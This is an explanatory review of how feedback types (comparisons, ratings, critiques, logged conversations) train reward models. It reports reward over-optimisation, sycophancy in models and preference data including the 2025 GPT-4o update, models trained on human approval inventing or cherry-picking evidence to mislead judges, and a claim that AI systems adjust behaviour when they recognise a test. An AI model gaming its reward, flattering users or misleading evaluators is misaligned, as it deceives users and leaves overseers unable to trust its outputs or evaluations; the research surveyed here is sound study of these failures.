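A program with access to the true reward can generate every kind of feedback in large amounts. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, pairwise comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. They used ten tasks, seven with simulated robots and three with cars. For each kind of feedback, they trained a reward model on 10,000 pieces of feedback and then used it to train a policy.

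The two descriptive kinds of feedback generally produced the best policies, but the descriptions contained no sentences. An algorithm grouped similar moments of behaviour into clusters, and each cluster's "description" was the average true reward of its moments. Ratings and comparisons covered whole stretches of up to 50 steps, and a comparison showed only which of two stretches had the higher total reward. Descriptions therefore came much closer to stating the reward function, so their success is unsurprising and is little evidence about critiques. The researchers acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect from people.

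Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. In Swimmer, for example, demonstrations worked best. This is evidence against the idea that comparisons are generally better, at least when a program gives the feedback and nobody has to spend time on a demonstration.

The researchers then added errors to the feedback. They shifted ratings and descriptions by random amounts, disturbed the demonstrations, and reversed some comparisons, mostly between stretches with similar rewards. As the errors grew, correlation with the true reward fell more for reward models trained on ratings and comparisons than for those trained on descriptions. The correlation for demonstrations started low but changed less.

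A moderate amount of error sometimes improved the policy, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the error kept the reward model from being too sensitive to tiny differences between similar behaviours. A reward model's accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy performed. In Humanoid, some policies did almost as well as the expert even though their reward models correlated only weakly with the true reward, while in Ant a high correlation went with poor performance.

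Using more kinds of feedback did not guarantee a better policy. Averaging the reward models from all six kinds matched the best single kind in one task, HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average kind in another, Walker2d. The simulated errors were simple random noise, and the researchers recommend measuring and modelling real people's errors instead.

### Feedback from logged conversations

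Real conversations provide unpaid human feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues used SDPO to train four models on 14,000 conversations in which users had replied to GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. In SDPO, the teacher is the model itself after reading the user's next message, so the model can't be learning from a stronger critic. The table shows scores before and after training, with parts of ArenaHard-v2 in the last two columns.

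| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
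| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Most of the gains are small, and the researchers give no margins of error for these tests. The filtered conversations came from a dataset containing about 3% of the original log, selected because users complained, corrected the model or asked for a revision. Random conversations from the same log helped less but did little harm.

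Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on the GPT replies in the log lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The improvement under SDPO must therefore have come from something other than imitating those replies, most likely the users' messages.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a model trained on preferences from the same conversations. Such a baseline was possible, since Kleine Buening and colleagues cite others who pair responses from before and after a user's feedback and train on the pairs with DPO. The Olmo results can't replace this baseline because DPO and SDPO used different data. From the same starting point, DPO raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 16 points and SDPO raised it by 0.9. Applying SDPO after DPO raised the score further, from 50.4 to 51.8, which suggests that the model learned something from the conversations that it hadn't learned from preference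 training, if the difference isn't noise.

SDPO learned much faster from simulated users with consistent tastes. One such user wanted short, casual answers suitable for a beginner. The trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% of the time after 200. Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the answers, so the result mainly shows that SDPO can learn what a particular simulated user keeps asking for.

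Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report less encouraging results with logged feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They had a stronger model write new replies to requests where users had complained about the original reply. In one version the stronger model was given the original reply and the complaint, and in the other it was given only the request. A reward model then compared the replies, with or without the complaint as input.

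| Comparison | Win rate, judge doesn't see the complaint | Win rate, judge sees the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Reply written without the complaint, against the original | 86% | 81% |
| Reply written with the complaint, against the original | 61% | 89% |
| Reply written with the complaint, against the one written without it | 19% | 48% |

Most of the improvement came from switching to a stronger model. Even when shown the user's complaint, the judge preferred the reply that addressed it only 48% of the time. Comparing the new replies only with the originals would have made the feedback appear responsible for an 89% win rate.

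However, the judge may have underestimated the benefit of the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that feedback led to more corrections of substance relative to changes in style, but that language models used as judges failed to prefer a valid response to a corrupted one. A judge that overlooks errors will also overlook the benefit of fixing them. The complaints were another source of error, because a model had to find them in the logs. In a test on fully annotated conversations, only 61% of the messages it identified as feedback were feedback.

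Liu and colleagues trained models on this data. Using the content of the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions. Reducing the feedback to good/bad labels wasn't reliably better. Training a model towards replies that users had praised and away from those they had criticised could make the model worse, and some of the praise came from users encouraging the model to help with harmful requests.

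## Errors of human judgement under both kinds of feedback

Annotators miss mistakes, disagree with one another and favour answers that match their own views. A model trained on their comparisons learns from these errors. Critiques written by the same people should contain most of the same errors, unless writing down a reason improves people's judgement or lets someone else catch the mistake. Researchers have studied these failures in preference training for years but have rarely tested critiques for them, so the conclusions about critiques rest more on how the methods work than on experiments.

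### Over-optimisation

In the early work on Atari games and summaries, optimising a policy too hard for a high reward-model score eventually made its real performance worse, a problem called over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops. People could not supply enough judgements, so the researchers replaced them with a six-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of its choices, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

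Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gold score followed one of two curves:

- Best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

A higher α means faster improvement at the start, and a higher β means an earlier decline. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N gives these results:

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality |
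|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In best-of-N sampling, quality peaks when N is about 150 and then declines, although the reward model's scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted their results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

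The decline came from learning a judge's standards from limited examples, not from human error, because the gold model's choices were correct by definition. Random noise in the learned score explains part of the decline. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, an output that scores two points above average is really only one point better. But such noise would only slow the improvement, so something else must cause the decline.

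DPO has no separate reward model, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not fix overoptimization.

More comparisons let a policy move further before quality suffers, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove this limit in a simplified model:

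gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the spread in quality among possible responses, K is the KL divergence the trainer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a response is relevant to a prompt. If pM rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the limit set by the data rises by only about 14%, and the trainer can usefully allow about 2.3 nats more divergence. In the proof, the quality of each response is independent of the others, but real reward models generalise between similar responses. The same square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern still fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model made those comparisons, so the experiments don't include human inconsistency.

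Nobody appears to have measured a similar curve for critiques. Scheurer and colleagues took a first step by measuring how far fine-tuning moved GPT-3 from its starting point. The KL divergence was 1.10 nats for ILF and 0.55 for fine-tuning on human-written summaries. They also give 3.17 for best-of-64, but ILF's lower figure doesn't show that it is safer. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, and they advise against comparing methods by KL divergence. The 3.17 also comes from a formula and refers to a different starting model.

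ILF may be less prone to over-optimisation because it imitates a fixed set of texts instead of searching for whatever scores highest, though repeated rounds could change that. Scheurer and colleagues ran up to three rounds, with 300 refinements in total, and saw no collapse in quality, but that is too little training to reveal one. Methods that convert critiques into a reward reintroduce a score that the model can exploit. Detailed feedback may still make this harder, as it did in Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment.

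### Sycophancy

Suppose the poster in the flatmate example tells a chatbot that her flatmate obviously owes the rent until August. One reply agrees with her, and another says that it depends on the lease. If annotators tend to choose replies like the first, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the policy learns to agree with users even when they are wrong, which is called sycophancy.

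*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

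The researchers then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so preference training can't be the only cause.

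Agreement is also often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated claims that deserved agreement from those that didn't, using an AI grader that matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
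|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's voters, who are users of a public website, strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators, who were recruited in five countries to study differences in values, slightly disfavoured it. These results weaken the explanation that people always reward flattery, and suggest that the way developers collect comparisons matters a great deal. Even with good data, a model could wrongly learn to agree in general from cases where agreement was right.

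The best-known failure involved labels on single responses. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A trial with a small number of users had looked positive. Such trials can include side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs ratings. The case shows that approval can mislead a developer, but not how much of the harm came from the thumbs data.

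Critiques can carry the same bias, especially when a model writes them. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Those assistants are now old, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related effect in a 2026 test of 14 models, in which placing a user's profile just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A trainer can reduce this risk by hiding the author's identity and opinions from the critic.

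Written criteria for an AI judge can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised them. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the problem lies in particular criteria rather than in rubrics generally.

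### Persuading the judges

A model can also earn approval by making its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. They trained seven-billion-parameter models with PPO to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

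| Source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of answers to such questions | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy tests of each program | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers, and wrote less readable programs that passed the judges' own tests. Only the second row uses pairwise comparisons, and the third uses no human judgements in training. The researchers designed the reward in the third case to imitate how people check programs, because they had noticed in a pilot study that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

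The experiment may also be unsound. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing these bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that these results may not demonstrate it. Until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code, the figures in the table are weak evidence.

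Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Critiques don't remove the incentive to mislead, because a judge who accepts a false answer on the strength of convincing evidence won't criticise that evidence. Asking for the most important fault may make people look harder than asking which of two answers is better, but no experiment here tests that. ILF does reduce the pressure in one respect, because it trains the model to imitate a limited number of refinements that a trainer can inspect, while PPO samples huge numbers of outputs and reinforces whatever scores higher, including tricks that no one intended. Showing critiques to judges, as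 OpenAI did with CriticGPT, is a more direct remedy.

### Annotators who disagree

A reward model usually learns from many people's comparisons without knowing who made which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is financial aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms a minority badly.

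Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and value an answer about the grant at 0 and an answer about something else at 1. The remaining 20% value them at 20 and 0. The answer about the grant has the higher average value, 4 compared with 0.8, but the other answer wins 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model scores it 1.39 points higher. A model trained on ratings would learn the averages and favour the answer about the grant, provided that people reported these values honestly and on the same scale.

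Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators also have a reason to lie, because pooled comparisons rank outputs as a Borda count does. If an annotator's favourite is D and its main rival is E, claiming that E is worse than some clearly bad output lowers E's average score and helps D. The existence of this incentive doesn't mean that annotators commonly act on it.

To address this, the researchers estimate a range of possible scores for each output. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data may be affecting people's choices. They tested the method on a mixture of comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict between the two goals. Penalising outputs with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's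 safety training.

Another approach is to learn a separate reward for each user. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that a leading method of this kind can fail without any obvious sign. The method summarises a user's past choices as a list of numbers, but when the choices are few or noisy, the reward model can learn to ignore the list and use a single reward for everyone. To detect this, Kim and Kim reversed all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A failed model gave both users the same list. Their own method trains the model to give the two users contrasting lists, which made the failure less common.

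A critique can reveal the hidden context. A student might write, "I can't afford college without aid, and this answer doesn't mention any." From this, the trainer can learn why the student dislikes the answer and who else might feel the same. ILF loses this advantage because its fine-tuning data leaves out the critique.

ILF would also combine people's views differently. Fine-tuning reproduces the proportions in its training texts, so if a fifth of the refinements mention the grant, the model should mention it about a fifth of the time. A policy that strongly maximises the pooled reward would almost never mention it. Neither policy would reliably help the students who need the grant unless it learned when to mention it, from the prompt or by asking the user.

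### Faults particular to critiques

An annotator comparing two responses can pick the wrong one, but the choice itself is clear. A written critique can name a fault that isn't there, and it can also be too vague to act on. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators reported that 92% of their critiques covered every important shortcoming, but they were assessing their own work.

Models may also fail to act on a good critique. Crowd workers found that only 57.4% of ILF's selected refinements addressed the critique's main point. The human-written ideal summaries did so just 74.0% of the time, although the annotator who criticised a summary also wrote the ideal one. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from vague critiques or from crowd workers who misjudged the summaries, so the refining model probably doesn't account for all of the remaining 42.6%.

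Most of the critiques in these experiments come from few people. Scheurer and colleagues used 31 annotators, and each post had only one critic. In 2022, the researchers who wrote the critiques also judged the results:

| How the model rewrote the draft | Win rate against the draft, 2022 | Win rate against the draft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a critique | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| With a critique | 60.5% | 63.9% |

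The critiques added about ten points when the critics judged the results, and four and a half when independent people judged them. The researchers may have written better critiques, or they may have favoured summaries that followed their own advice. The difference could also be due to chance, since the 2022 test used only 100 posts.

Using one critic per output matters because one person's judgement is unreliable, as the ratings from Broukhim and colleagues showed. Their participants also favoured longer responses and whichever response they saw second. A trainer can cancel the order effect in comparisons by varying the order, and a reward model averages out other random errors over thousands of pairs. Averaging critiques is harder because a trainer first has to decide which ones make the same point. Averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares, such as a preference for longer responses.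 That bias probably affected refinements too, since judges tended to prefer the longest one.

Feedback from ordinary users includes mistaken complaints. When users told Claude 1.3 that they didn't think its answer was right, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Newer models may resist such challenges better, but if a model accepts a false complaint, training on its revised answer will teach it the user's error.

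Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users can also give misleading feedback on purpose. Attackers can manipulate comparisons and thumbs ratings too, but only by approving or rejecting what the model has already written, while a written message can describe behaviour the model has never shown. A trainer who uses messages from the public therefore needs to filter them for harmful requests as well as relevance.

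### Whether a written reason is easier to check

Defenders of critiques can reply that others can check a written reason. When the annotator writes that "refuses" is wrong because the landlord has agreed to a replacement, anyone can check her claim against the post. If she only chooses A over B, a reviewer can read the post and disagree with her choice, but can't tell whether she misread the post or cared about something else.

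The GPT-4o update is the closest thing to a real example, though the comments came from testers and were not training data. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results and users' reactions were good. It later concluded that the testers had noticed something its measurements had not captured, and promised to let qualitative concerns block a release. The testers' comments contained information that approval ratings didn't, but they were vague, and the testers had not specifically identified sycophancy. Feedback in words helps only if it is specific enough to investigate and someone acts on it.

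An annotator's stated reason may pass a check and still not be why they made the judgement. An annotator who prefers a summary because it is longer might say that it covers more of the post, which could also be true. Checking every reason also takes time that the trainer could use to collect second opinions.

Comparisons are easier to check in bulk than one at a time. Sharma and colleagues found the preference for agreement by analysing thousands of choices made without stated reasons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by the type and validity of users' claims, then rebalancing it before training. Such an audit can reveal a bias that annotators would never mention because they don't know they have it. Critiques are better for finding a specific mistake in a single judgement, such as a misread post.
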